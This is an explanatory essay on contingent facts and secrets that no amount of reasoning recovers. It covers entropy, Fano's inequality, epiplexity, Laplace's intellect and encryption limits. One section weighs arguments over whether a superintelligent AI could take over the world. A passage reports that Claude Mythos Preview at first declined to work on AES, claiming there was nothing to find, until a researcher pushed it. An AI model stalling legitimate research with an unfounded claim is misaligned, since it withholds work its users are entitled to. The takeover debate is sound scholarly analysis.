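# Contingent facts and secrets that reasoning cannot recover

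## What makes a fact unreachable by reasoning

Reasoning draws conclusions from information the reasoner already has, and some facts do not follow from that information, however good the reasoning. Suppose a clerk rolls a ten-sided die four times, writes the four digits on a slip of paper and locks the slip in a drawer. Someone in another building who tries to guess the number has one chance in 10,000 of being right, however well they reason. A machine that can prove every provable theorem would have the same chance, because the information available to it would be the same whatever the clerk had rolled.

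Cases like this one come up in probability theory, cryptography and the work of intelligence agencies. They also come up in the debate on artificial intelligence (AI), where people disagree about how much power a system far more intelligent than humans would gain from its intelligence, and how much it would still have to find out by looking, reading and asking.

The digits on the slip are a *contingent fact*, meaning a fact that could have been otherwise and that no theorem or law of nature settles by itself. The laws of mechanics governed the die as it tumbled, but they are as compatible with a 7 as with a 2. They yield a digit only when combined with particulars about this throw, which the laws don't supply. Someone with a precise enough film of the throw might have computed the result before the die came to rest. Because the clerk knows the number and tells nobody, it is also a *secret*,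 meaning a contingent fact that someone knows and keeps from others. If the die had rolled under a cabinet where nobody read it, its result would have been contingent but not a secret.

### Bits and entropy

The standard measure of how much the reasoner lacks comes from information theory. Its founding paper, Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), measured information by the logarithm of the number of possibilities. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the *bit*, a word Shannon credits to the statistician J. W. Tukey. One bit is the uncertainty of one fair coin toss, and n bits correspond to 2^n equally likely possibilities. A decimal digit comes to about 3.32 bits, so the four-digit code in the drawer comes to about 13.3. If the clerk truthfully answered yes-or-no questions about the code, 14 would always be enough to identify it. The logarithm makes uncertainties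 add up. A second drawer with its own four dice rolls brings the total to 26.6 bits, although the number of combinations rises from ten thousand to a hundred million.

Possibilities are often not equally likely, and then the measure is *entropy*, the average uncertainty about an unknown, in bits. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

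Suppose the clerk had picked the digits herself instead of rolling for them, and the reasoner knows that clerks pick 1234 half the time and otherwise choose evenly among the remaining codes. That knowledge lowers the entropy from 13.3 bits to about 7.6. Entropy is an average, though, and can make a code seem harder to guess than it is. If the 7.6 bits came from about 200 equally likely codes, one guess would succeed once in 200 tries. Here, guessing 1234 succeeds half the time. Intelligence helps wherever a choice has a pattern like this one, and rolling dice removes the pattern.

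### Four reasons why a fact can be out of reach

In the dice example, none of the reasoner's evidence depends on the number. All 10,000 answers fit that evidence equally well, and a computer running for a century could not rule any of them out. Only new data would help, which here means opening the drawer or getting the clerk to talk.

In other cases the data do determine the answer, but finding it takes too much computation. The rules of chess give each position a definite value under perfect play, which is a win, a draw or a loss, but a complete table of those values would be astronomically large. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on what would stay hidden from a superintelligence, considers whether a compact formula could replace the table. The best attempt it cites is a DeepMind network with 270 million parameters, trained on the evaluations of the chess engine Stockfish. Without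 any search during play, the network reached a blitz rating near 2900, which is grandmaster level, but it still fell short of Stockfish. Longer searches can also stop helping. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, describes a test on 100 middle-game positions in which Stockfish was as likely to pick the best move after examining 2^23 positions (about 8 million) as after 2^30 (about a billion). The test judged the best move only by a longer search with the same engine, so it shows where the engine's choice settles, not whether that choice is correct.

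The value of a chess position follows from the rules, so it is not a contingent fact. But contingent facts can be out of reach for a similar reason. For example, an encrypted letter contains its whole text, but nobody may have enough computing power to unscramble it. A cleverer reasoner might find a shortcut to unscrambling the letter, but no such shortcut exists in the case of the drawer.

Other questions, such as what the clerk's die will show tomorrow, have no answer yet. In Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*, Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, calls such questions mysteries and distinguishes them from puzzles, such as how many missiles the Soviet Union had and where it kept them. Somebody could find the answer to a puzzle, while the answer to a mystery depends on how a large number of factors, some of them unknown, will interact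 later. A Fox News commentary makes a similar point with Shakespeare. A spy might learn Richard III's murderous plan from his henchman, but Macbeth himself does not know whether he can kill the king. Forecasting can also change some of these outcomes. A market forecast can move the market, as *The Structure of Opacity* observes, though a weather forecast does not change the weather.

Unsettled matters are easy to confuse with hidden ones. A good part of the September 11, 2001 plot was a secret before the hijackers boarded their planes, because a plan existed and the plotters knew it. Treverton counts the plot as a mystery until that point, which seems too generous to the agencies, since FBI agents in Minneapolis and Phoenix had already sent warnings that nobody followed up.

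Finally, a fact can become unreachable after its traces disappear. Suppose the clerk made a practice throw before the real ones, paid no attention to it and picked the die up again. That throw had a result, but no slip or memory records it, and the sound and warmth it gave off dispersed long ago. According to *The Structure of Opacity*, a superintelligence could infer more from surviving traces than people can, but it could not recover bits that the world no longer contains. It is harder to say whether the world ever destroys such bits or only scatters them too widely for anyone to collect, but in either case the result of the clerk's throw cannot be recovered in practice.

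Some of these reasons are more certain than others. The number in the drawer can't be calculated because the example is set up that way. The claim that a computation needs too many computing resources usually depends on the present state of research, because no general procedure can decide whether a process has a shortcut, and proving that none exists is among the hardest open problems in mathematics. It is therefore much less certain that no AI could ever compute something than that no AI could work out a fair dice roll it has no data about.

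### Derivable and contingent secrets

Governments classify many facts that others could work out for themselves. In February 1946 the physicist L. N. Ridenour explained to a US Senate committee on atomic energy how such facts differ from true secrets. If someone says, "I am thinking of a number, but I shall keep it a secret", the listener can learn the number only if the speaker tells. If the speaker instead withholds the critical mass of uranium-235, the amount needed for a bomb, the listener has to find it out alone, which is annoying but possible. *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, a chapter on the principles of government classification, quotes this testimony and bases its scheme on the distinction. How a device must work, given physics, is a derivable secret (the chapter's "objective" kind), while the current location of a particular device is a contingent one ("subjective"). Only the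 location is a secret under the strict definition. Ridenour thought the wider usage misleading, but it is too common to avoid.

Derivable secrets tend to be long and technical, so they take lengthy reports to convey and usually other scientists to understand. They also do not change, so a rival who starts late can still arrive at the same answer. Reasoning alone is rarely enough to do this. The chapter's example is the number of neutrons that a uranium-235 nucleus releases when it splits, and finding that number takes competent scientists with the proper materials and equipment. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, told Congress in 1945 that other nations could repeat the development work if they put in the money, labor and time, and that it was "merely a case of relative speed". Greater intelligence would presumably speed up such work, so derivable secrets are the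 ones that a very capable AI threatens most directly.

A contingent secret can be tiny. The time and place of an invasion fit on one line, and anyone can understand them. If a submarine is equally likely to be anywhere in a patrol area of a million square kilometers, an opponent needs only about 20 bits of information to know which square kilometer it is in. The opponent can use physics to work out how far the boat could have sailed since its last sighting, which shrinks the area, but not to pick the square. Such a short secret is easy to steal and pass on, but its holder can change it almost at the last moment. The secret also expires soon, since the invasion itself reveals the date. The New York Review of Books defines a secret that matters as any state undertaking that needs to stay unknown, unobserved or unanticipated to succeed. Its examples, both contingent, are the planned time and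 place of the 1944 landing in France and Boris Yeltsin's plan to devalue the ruble.

Weapon designs are hard to classify. *Subjective and Objective Secrets* counts them as objective because a competent rival can arrive at a working design. It also notes that one fact of nature usually permits several technical solutions. Which one the other side built is therefore a contingent fact, and a defender may need to know it to jam or evade the weapon.

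### Laplace's intellect

The opposite view, that a great enough mind would not need spies, goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in his *Essay on probabilities* of 1814. Laplace held that the present state of the universe is the effect of its earlier state and the cause of the next one. He then imagined an intelligence that knew, at a single instant, all the forces in nature and the situation of every being, and that was vast enough to analyze these data. Such an intelligence would be uncertain of nothing and would see the past and the future as plainly as the present.

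The intellect Laplace imagines would know the number on the slip in the drawer, but not by reasoning, because its data already include the position of every particle of ink on the slip. Laplace supposes that it knows all the laws of nature, can calculate without limit and has a complete inventory of the world at one moment. He does not explain how anyone could get the inventory. His claim is about determinism, and it leaves open how much a reasoner with ordinary data could know.

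Laplace acknowledged the gap, writing that the human mind would always remain infinitely removed from the intelligence he described, and that probability is relative partly to our ignorance and partly to our knowledge. The number in the drawer has a probability of one in 10,000 for the guesser but is a certainty for the clerk. Laplace's main example of successful prediction, the return of Halley's comet, also began with records. Alexis Clairaut could calculate how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would shift the comet's next passage only after Edmond Halley had recognized the same comet in the sightings of 1531, 1607 and 1682.

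There are reasons to doubt that anything could hold the complete inventory. Scientific American describes David Wolpert's proof that any universe of a very general kind contains some quantities that no device within that universe can infer. The article applies this proof to Laplace's intellect. An approximate inventory may not be enough either, because in chaotic systems small errors in the data grow until the forecast is worthless.

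### The argument about AI

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker accuses people who write AI doom scenarios of confusing a future artificial general intelligence with Laplace's intellect. His argument has the following steps.

1. To gain decisive power over people who resist, an agent needs particular facts about them, such as where their forces are, what keys protect their systems and what they intend to do.
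2. Many of these facts are contingent, and the agent cannot derive them from the data it already holds.
3. More intelligence means better use of data, and does not in itself supply any new data.
4. Therefore intelligence alone does not give decisive power.

The conclusion applies only to what an agent can gain by better reasoning alone. An agent with cameras, network access or informants might still obtain the same facts.

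Pinker argues that any real intelligent system has to acquire knowledge by engaging with the world one domain at a time, at the pace of events. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, reach a similar conclusion from unpredictability rather than secrecy, arguing that even unbounded cognitive ability would not bring unbounded skill in dealing with the world. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* argues that exponentially more knowledge may improve prediction only modestly, but concedes that a small edge can be enough to dominate stock trading. Computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, reject the idea that an AI would conquer the world by playing "3-dimensional chess".

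The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), fears that autonomous machines would outsmart and manipulate people. Other critics argue that a capable planner can often do without hidden facts by choosing plans that work whatever those facts are.

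## How much a body of data can say about an unknown fact

The guesser in the dice example has no evidence about the code, but most reasoners have some evidence about the fact they want. Bits measure how far that evidence narrows the answer. Suppose an army has its command post at one of 1,024 sites, all equally likely as far as its opponent knows. The opponent lacks 10 bits of information about the location, because 1,024 is 2^10. Then a captured fuel receipt reveals which of 16 districts the post is in. Each district has 64 sites, so the opponent still lacks 6 bits, and the receipt has supplied 4.

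### Remaining uncertainty and mutual information

Evidence seldom divides the possibilities so neatly. Shannon's *Mathematical Theory of Communication* covers the general case by averaging. Take each form the data could have, work out how uncertain the fact would be given those data, and weight the result by the probability of getting them. The average is the *conditional entropy*, or remaining uncertainty. With F for the fact and D for the data, it is

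$$H(F \mid D) = -\sum_{f,d} p(f,d)\,\log_2 p(f \mid d)$$

Here p(f, d) is the probability that the fact is f and the data are d, and p(f | d) is the probability of f for someone who knows d. These are the probabilities a perfect reasoner would assign, so the formula gives the uncertainty left after the best possible use of the data. The amount by which the data lower the uncertainty is the *mutual information*:

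$$I(F;D) = H(F) - H(F \mid D)$$

For the command post, this is 10 − 6 = 4 bits. It is zero if the fact and the data are independent. It can't exceed the entropy of the data, so the answers to n yes-or-no questions supply at most n bits.

Shannon showed that, on average, knowing D never raises the uncertainty about F, though a particular value of D can. The clerk who picks the code 1234 half the time leaves a guesser with 7.6 bits of uncertainty. If the guesser asks whether today's code is 1234 and learns that it is not, 9,999 equally likely codes remain and the uncertainty rises to 13.3 bits. If the code is 1234, no uncertainty remains. The average of the two cases is 6.6 bits, one bit lower than before.

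### Why analysis cannot add to the data

Let G be anything the opponent computes from the receipt, such as a translation, a map or a guess at the site. The *data-processing inequality*, which Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, use to derive limits on every possible algorithm, is

$$I(F;G) \le I(F;D)$$

It applies whenever G depends on the fact only through the data. The proof has two steps.

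1. Someone who has only G is at least as uncertain about F as someone who has both G and D, by Shannon's rule that more knowledge never raises the average uncertainty.
2. Someone who has D gains nothing from also having G, because G is only a calculation on D. If the calculation uses random numbers, they have no connection with F.

So the uncertainty given G is at least as large as the uncertainty given D. The proof holds for any calculation, however long or sophisticated.

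The condition on G is easy to violate without noticing. An analyst who remembers that this army tends to camp near rivers is using a second source, and a language model uses whatever it has retained from its training text. D has to include all of this information. The inequality doesn't limit what new observations can reveal. If the opponent uses the receipt to decide where to send a drone, the drone's pictures are additional data.

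This limit applies to particle physics. The Large Hadron Collider produces 40 million proton collisions a second, and its selection systems have microseconds to decide which ones to keep. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, argue that larger models cannot recover information that the detectors never recorded, so the steady gains that language models have made with size need not carry over to physics. They also apply the inequality to data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with altered copies. Rotated pictures of galaxies help a network learn, but they contain only the original pictures and the assumption that orientation makes no difference.

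### From missing bits to wrong answers

Robert Fano of MIT found in the early 1950s how to turn missing bits into a minimum rate of error. Suppose the opponent's guess G is wrong with probability Pₑ. How uncertain can someone be who knows only the guess? They could first ask whether it is right, and the answer to that is worth at most one bit. If it is right, no uncertainty remains. If it is wrong, 1,023 sites remain, which is just under 10 bits, but this happens only in a fraction Pₑ of cases. For M possible answers the uncertainty given G is therefore at most 1 + Pₑ log₂ M. By the data-processing inequality it is also at least H(F | D), and so

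$$P_e \ge \frac{H(F \mid D) - 1}{\log_2 M}$$

This is the simplified form of *Fano's inequality*. With 6 of the 10 bits missing, the error rate is at least (6 − 1)/10, or 50%. No person or machine analyzing the same data can name the right site more than about half the time.

An attacker may not need the exact site, however. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of the formula that counts a near miss as a success. If one strike covers a cluster of 16 neighboring sites, the attacker only has to pick the right cluster out of 64, which is a 6-bit problem. With the same 4 bits of data, the attacker must then be wrong at least 1 − (4 + 1)/6 of the time, or about 17%. For questions with two answers, the simplified formula gives a negative number, so a sharper version is needed. It shows that someone with half a bit of information on an evenly balanced yes-or-no question must be wrong at least 11%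 of the time.

### The chance of the best guess

Fano's inequality sets a minimum error rate, but the actual rate can be much higher. Someone with the fuel receipt has a 1-in-64 chance of naming the site, so the error rate is over 98%. Other evidence that provides the same 4 bits can be far more useful for a single guess. One example is a captured logbook that names the site, with a 60% chance that water damage has made the entry unreadable. Another is an informant who names the right site half the time and otherwise names a wrong one at random.

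| Evidence | Remaining uncertainty | Best single guess is right | Post found within 64 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel receipt | 6 bits | 1.6% | 100% |
| Logbook | 6 bits | 40% | 44% |
| Informant | 6 bits | 50% | 53% |

An opponent with one missile should prefer the informant, who does almost as well as Fano's inequality allows, while one with time to search 64 sites should prefer the receipt. The remaining uncertainty is the same in each row to within a thousandth of a bit, so the opponent cannot use it to choose between them.

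*Min-entropy* is −log₂ of the probability that the best guess is right, so it depends only on the first guess. It is 6 bits after the receipt, 1.3 after the logbook and 1 after the informant's tip. For the clerk who likes 1234, it is 1 bit, far below the entropy. Min-entropy is the safer measure for a password or key because an attacker will try the most likely value first.

### When computing seems to create knowledge

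Mathematicians derive new theorems from old axioms without observing anything. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, became stronger than any human using only the rules and games it played against itself. The data-processing inequality seems to rule out both. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that, on Shannon's account, a program like AlphaZero has learned next to nothing, although its network holds megabytes of information.

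The conflict disappears because Shannon's probabilities are those of a perfect reasoner, who has already drawn every conclusion from what is given. Theorems and the values of chess positions are such conclusions, so a perfect reasoner has no uncertainty about them. AlphaZero's training put what the rules of chess already determined into a usable form.

Shannon's measure can't register this kind of progress. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed one that can. They replace the perfect reasoner with a family 𝒱 of predictors that a particular observer is able to run. A predictor q looks at the data and assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true one. If it gave the truth a probability of 1/8, the penalty is 3 bits. The observer's uncertainty is the lowest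 average penalty that any predictor in the family can reach, and *usable information* is the amount by which the data lower it:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(F \mid D) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(F \mid D)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(D \to F) = H_{\mathcal V}(F) - H_{\mathcal V}(F \mid D)$$

If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, these are Shannon's quantities again. With a smaller family, the data-processing inequality can fail. Xu and colleagues use the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a common cipher whose encryption key is public. In Shannon's sense the scrambled text carries exactly as much information about the subject of the message as the plain text does, since unlimited computing could turn one into the other. But software for reading ordinary language gets almost nothing from the scrambled version. Decrypting the message creates usable information, even though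 the decryption adds no data. (Some ciphers have perfect secrecy, which means that the scrambled text carries no information about the message even in Shannon's sense, and then no amount of computing helps.)

Finzi and colleagues object that this measure limits only the effort of running a predictor, not the effort of finding one. A decryption program with the right key written into it runs quickly, but someone without the key would first have to search for it.

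### Structure and randomness for a limited observer

Finzi and colleagues also wanted to separate what an observer can learn from what will always look random to it. Their starting point is data compression. To send someone a body of data X in as few bits as possible, one can first send a program that describes its regularities and then send whatever the program fails to predict. Let T be a limit on running time, and among all programs P that respect it, choose the one with the smallest total:

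$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

The length of the winning program, |P\*|, is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that an observer with this budget can extract. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that the observer still cannot predict.

Configuration files full of API keys, the random strings that programs use as passwords, have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can specify that every character is random and there is nothing more to learn. Someone who studied a million such keys would be no better at guessing the next one. More computing doesn't help either. No predictor can do better on average than the true probabilities, so time-bounded entropy can never fall below Shannon's entropy.

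An observer's uncertainty about an unknown fact, given some data, has two parts. The *information barrier* is Shannon's remaining uncertainty, which no amount of computing can remove. Any uncertainty above that is a *computational barrier*, which enough computing would remove. A more capable AI could lower only the computational barrier.

An experiment in the same paper shows the two barriers together. It uses cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next color from its current color and those of its two neighbors. The researchers gave language models a random row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. The first row completely determines the later one, so by Shannon's measure no uncertainty remains under any rule. Under rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, the models soon predicted perfectly. Under rule 54 they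 kept improving slowly, and under rule 30 they made no progress.

In another test, the researchers ran rule 30 for only four steps on 32 cells and hid some of the starting cells from the model. With enough training, the model's uncertainty about the result fell to the number of hidden bits, which is the information barrier. The computation needed to reach this barrier grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits.

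An observer with more computing power can usually extract more structure from data, leaving less that looks random. Finzi and colleagues present this as a typical trend, and they found an exception in another test with rule 54. Models with a small compute budget learned an increasingly elaborate set of shortcuts. Past a certain budget, a model that could work through the intermediate steps predicted the data better, probably because it had learned the simple rule itself. Its program was also shorter, so the epiplexity dropped sharply. A larger budget can never increase the total of the two terms, structure and apparent randomness.

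Nobody can search through all programs, so the published figures are estimates made by training neural networks. For a collection of small photographs, over 99% of the information counted as random, most of it in the exact values of pixels. Some of that could be structure that a better method would find. *Compositional Objectives*, a follow-up from September 2026, notes that the existing estimation methods don't naturally provide a low-compute signal for steering a network's training.

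An observer often can't tell which barrier it has run into. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. If it stretches a 256-bit seed into a million-bit string, the string's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a secure generator, the string's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length for any observer limited to *polynomial time*, meaning a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Without the seed, such an observer can't distinguish the string from a million coin tosses. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

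### Answers that known fast methods miss

Computational barriers also appear where nobody has tried to hide anything. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair of people in a population of a million know each other. By chance alone, the largest circle in which everyone knows everyone else will have fewer than 40 members. If 100 people picked at random are then all introduced to one another, a complete list of who knows whom almost certainly determines who the 100 are, because no other circle will be that large. A search with unlimited computing time would find them, but the known fast methods work reliably only when the hidden circle has at least roughly a thousand members, the square root of the population. Computer scientists call the task of finding the hidden circle the *planted clique problem*, and the range between 40 and a thousand a *statistical-computational gap*.

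Extra data can sometimes make up for limited computing. Finzi and colleagues cite the example of detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many measured variables. Berthet and Rigollet showed in 2013 that some procedures can do this with the theoretical minimum number of samples, but that every polynomial-time procedure needs more. Their result rests on an unproven assumption about which problems are hard, so a better algorithm could still narrow the gap.

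Limited memory can greatly increase the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose a secret is a string of n binary digits. Each example consists of a random string of the same length and whether the number of places where both strings have a 1 is odd or even. Slightly more than n examples are usually enough to determine the secret, and storing them takes about n² bits. Raz proved in 2018 that a learner whose memory grows more slowly than n² needs exponentially many examples.

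## Encryption keys: missing information and costly computation

Someone who intercepts an encrypted message may have too little information to recover it, or enough information but too little computing power, depending mainly on the length of the key. The *key* is a secret number or string that the sender uses to scramble the message and the receiver uses to unscramble it. The scrambled text is the *ciphertext*. Cryptographers assume that the interceptor has the ciphertext, knows the method and lacks only the key.

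### The one-time pad

A *one-time pad* is a random key as long as the message, which its owners use once and then destroy. Smart's textbook *Cryptography* gives the example of encrypting the message HELLO with the key FUIAT. With the letters numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25, the sender adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message and subtracts 26 whenever the sum exceeds 25. H (7) plus F (5) gives 12, which is M, and the whole word becomes MYTLH. The receiver subtracts the key to recover HELLO.

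An interceptor who tries every key will find HELLO, but also LATER under the key BYAHQ and NEVER under ZUYHQ. Every five-letter text appears under some key, because subtracting the text from the ciphertext gives that key. The proof that the ciphertext is useless to the interceptor takes three steps.

1. There are 26^5 possible keys, about 11.9 million, and all are equally likely.
2. For any message m, exactly one key produces the ciphertext c = MYTLH. The probability of this ciphertext is therefore 1/26^5, whatever the message was.
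3. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a message for someone who has seen the ciphertext:

$$P(m \mid c) = \frac{P(m)\,P(c \mid m)}{P(c)} = P(m)$$

Both P(c | m) and P(c) equal 1/26^5, so they cancel. An interceptor who gave HELLO a 10% chance beforehand should still give it 10%, having learned only that somebody sent five letters. Shannon called this *perfect secrecy*.

Shannon also proved, in a 1949 paper on secrecy systems, that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages. Every message must remain possible given the ciphertext, so for each message there must be a key that decrypts the ciphertext to it. A single key can't decrypt the same ciphertext to two different messages, so each message needs a different key. The entropy of the key must also be at least the entropy of the message.

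This makes the pad inconvenient. Two people who can secretly exchange a long pad could exchange a message of the same length the same way. The pad helps only because they can exchange it before they know what they will need to say. They also can't safely reuse the pad, a mistake codebreakers have exploited, because subtracting one ciphertext from the other removes the key and leaves the difference between the two messages.

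### How much ciphertext determines the key

Most ciphers use one short key for a lot of text. As the ciphertext gets longer, fewer wrong keys decrypt it into sensible text. The *unicity distance* is Shannon's name for the length at which only one key is left. Hellman (1977), in *An Extension of the Shannon Theory Approach to Cryptography*, derives it by counting the wrong keys that remain.

1. A key with an entropy of H(K) bits has 2^H(K) equally likely values.
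2. A letter chosen at random from 26 carries 4.7 bits, but a letter of English carries only about 1.5, because spelling, grammar and sense rule out most combinations. The difference, D, is the *redundancy* of the language, about 3.2 bits a letter.
3. Suppose a wrong key turns the ciphertext into a random string of N letters. The chance that such a string makes sense is 2^(−ND).
4. The expected number of wrong keys that give a sensible text is therefore

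$$\bar n = \left(2^{H(K)} - 1\right) 2^{-ND} \approx 2^{H(K) - ND}$$

This number drops below one when N exceeds the unicity distance:

$$N_0 = \frac{H(K)}{D}$$

In a simple substitution cipher, each letter always stands for the same other letter. There are 26! possible keys, which is 88.4 bits, so the unicity distance is 88.4/3.2, or about 28 letters. With 20 letters of ciphertext, about 20 million wrong keys would still produce readable English, whereas with 40 letters the expected number is about one trillionth. Hellman notes that this agrees well with the experience of the American codebreaker William Friedman, who reported that practically every such cryptogram of 25 letters or more could be solved.

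Modern ciphers often have 128-bit keys. A computer usually stores each character of English in a byte (8 bits), so the redundancy is about 6.5 bits a byte. The unicity distance is therefore 128/6.5, or about 20 bytes, which is less than one line of an email. An attacker who already knows part of the message (a *crib*) needs only 16 bytes of it, since known text has no uncertainty left. Doubling the key to 256 bits raises the distance for unknown English only to about 40 bytes.

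The formula assumes that wrong keys produce random strings, but some ciphers are harder to break than it predicts. Hellman imagines a language in which all letters are equally common and each one comes three times in a row. Simple substitution would be unbreakable in that language, because every key would turn the ciphertext into an equally plausible text. Compressing a message before encrypting it also increases the unicity distance, and perfect compression would make it infinite. But nobody can compress real text perfectly, and most messages are far longer than 20 bytes.

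Nearly all encryption in use relies on the key taking too much computation to find. A randomly chosen key cannot be deduced before its owner uses it, but once a sentence or two has been encrypted, the ciphertext normally contains enough information to determine the key. In public-key systems such as RSA, the public key alone determines the private key.

### The cost of trying every key

The simplest attack is to try all the keys. In 2025 the Bitcoin network computed about 10^21 hashes a second. A comparable network testing keys at that rate would need about 11 billion years to try all 2^128 keys, and on average half that time to find the right one. Smart's textbook counts 2^80 operations as infeasible, but this network would finish them in about 20 minutes.

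For longer keys, energy sets a limit that better chips cannot remove. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the background radiation in space, this is 2.6 × 10^−23 joules. A counter that erased just one bit at each step would need 3 × 10^54 joules to reach 2^256, roughly the energy that 25 billion stars like the Sun radiate in their lifetimes.

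The same calculation for 2^128 gives 9 × 10^15 joules, which a one-gigawatt power station generates in about three and a half months. Testing a key takes far more work than adding one to a counter, and real chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Still, this limit alone does not protect a 128-bit key. The limit also applies only to operations that erase information, so a reversible computer could in principle avoid it. Most importantly, these figures do not apply to an attacker who finds a shortcut around exhaustive search.

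### Shortcuts found by an AI model

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported two such shortcuts, both found by its model Claude Mythos Preview. Each cost about $100,000 in computing to develop, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

One was an attack on HAWK, a *digital signature scheme*. The owner of a private key uses it to sign a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An attacker who recovers the private key can forge signatures, but not read messages. HAWK was a candidate in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition for signatures that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Its security depends on a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Mythos found a symmetry of this lattice that nobody had exploited, which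 reduces the search for the key to a problem in half as many dimensions.

The attack is practical only against HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a challenge. It reduces the expected number of operations from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected running time as three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. *Beyond LWE* (2026), a study of alternatives for encryption that could resist quantum computers, puts the drop at 2^150 to 2^108 for HAWK-512 and 2^288 to 2^182 for HAWK-1024, which leaves both far from practical to attack. The exponent falls by less than half in all three versions, so Anthropic's summary that the attack cuts the key strength in half somewhat overstates its effect.

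The other target was AES, the cipher that protects most stored and transmitted data. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten successive rounds, and researchers routinely test versions with fewer rounds. The best previous attack on seven rounds had to try 256 possible values of one unknown quantity. Mythos devised a calculation that gives the same result for all 256, so the attack no longer has to try each one. The new calculation is slower, but with some further savings the attack became 200 to 800 times faster.

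The attack is still theoretical. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), writes that it takes 2^89 operations, after the attacker has got the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 texts of the attacker's choice. He calls it a modest improvement on work from 2013 and doubts whether the whole speedup would remain if someone worked out every detail.

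The HAWK attack took much less effort to check than the AES attack, which nobody can run. Anyone can run the HAWK program and see whether the key it recovers produces valid signatures. Two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES method, which the model had found in a week.

Neither result broke a system in use, because nobody had deployed HAWK and real AES runs at least ten rounds. The HAWK attack is still serious, and Green stresses that it required no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough application of tools specialists already had. The Anthropic researcher who supervised the work had a background in theoretical computer science but not in lattices, and the search, development and verification took about 60 hours. A shortage of experts with time to examine HAWK seems to have partly protected it. AES has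 had much more scrutiny, and Mythos initially resisted working on it, responding that there was nothing to find, until a researcher told it to keep looking for new ideas.

HAWK left NIST's competition on July 29, the day after the announcement (*Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families*, 2026). Another team had independently attacked it using a different mathematical approach and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). Anthropic also reported a preliminary attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The best earlier attack needed 2^98 pairs of texts, while the new one needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted texts and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) reports that models tested on CryptanalysisBench, a collection of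 ciphers for testing cryptanalysis, found a previously unknown attack on the cipher SpoC and an error in a published security proof.

Green expects AI to make more progress against public-key systems than against ciphers like AES. The designers of AES could make it as messy as they liked, whereas a public-key system needs a mathematical problem that is hard for everyone except the holder of the private key. People have found only a handful of suitable problems, and too few researchers have studied them to rule out better attacks.

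### Quantum computers

RSA's public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can factor the product can work out the private key. For the common 2048-bit version, this would take many trillions of years, according to Metz in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor the product quickly. His method also works against *elliptic-curve* systems, which rely on a different problem and use shorter keys. Quantum computers calculate with *qubits*, physical units that can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Qubits are prone to errors, so an attack needs many extra qubits to correct those errors.

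In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking 2048-bit RSA would take 20 million qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. In March 2026 Google researchers estimated that a 256-bit elliptic-curve key could be broken in minutes with fewer than 500,000 qubits. No existing machine comes close to these requirements. But the estimated number of qubits for RSA fell by a factor of 20 through better algorithms and error correction alone, without assuming more reliable qubits.

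Ciphers like AES are less exposed to quantum attacks. A quantum method called Grover's algorithm can find a 128-bit key in about 2^64 steps, but the steps must run one after another, so at a million steps a second the search would take nearly 600,000 years. Splitting the work among a million quantum computers would make it only a thousand times faster. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, therefore calls the common belief that keys must double in length a misconception.

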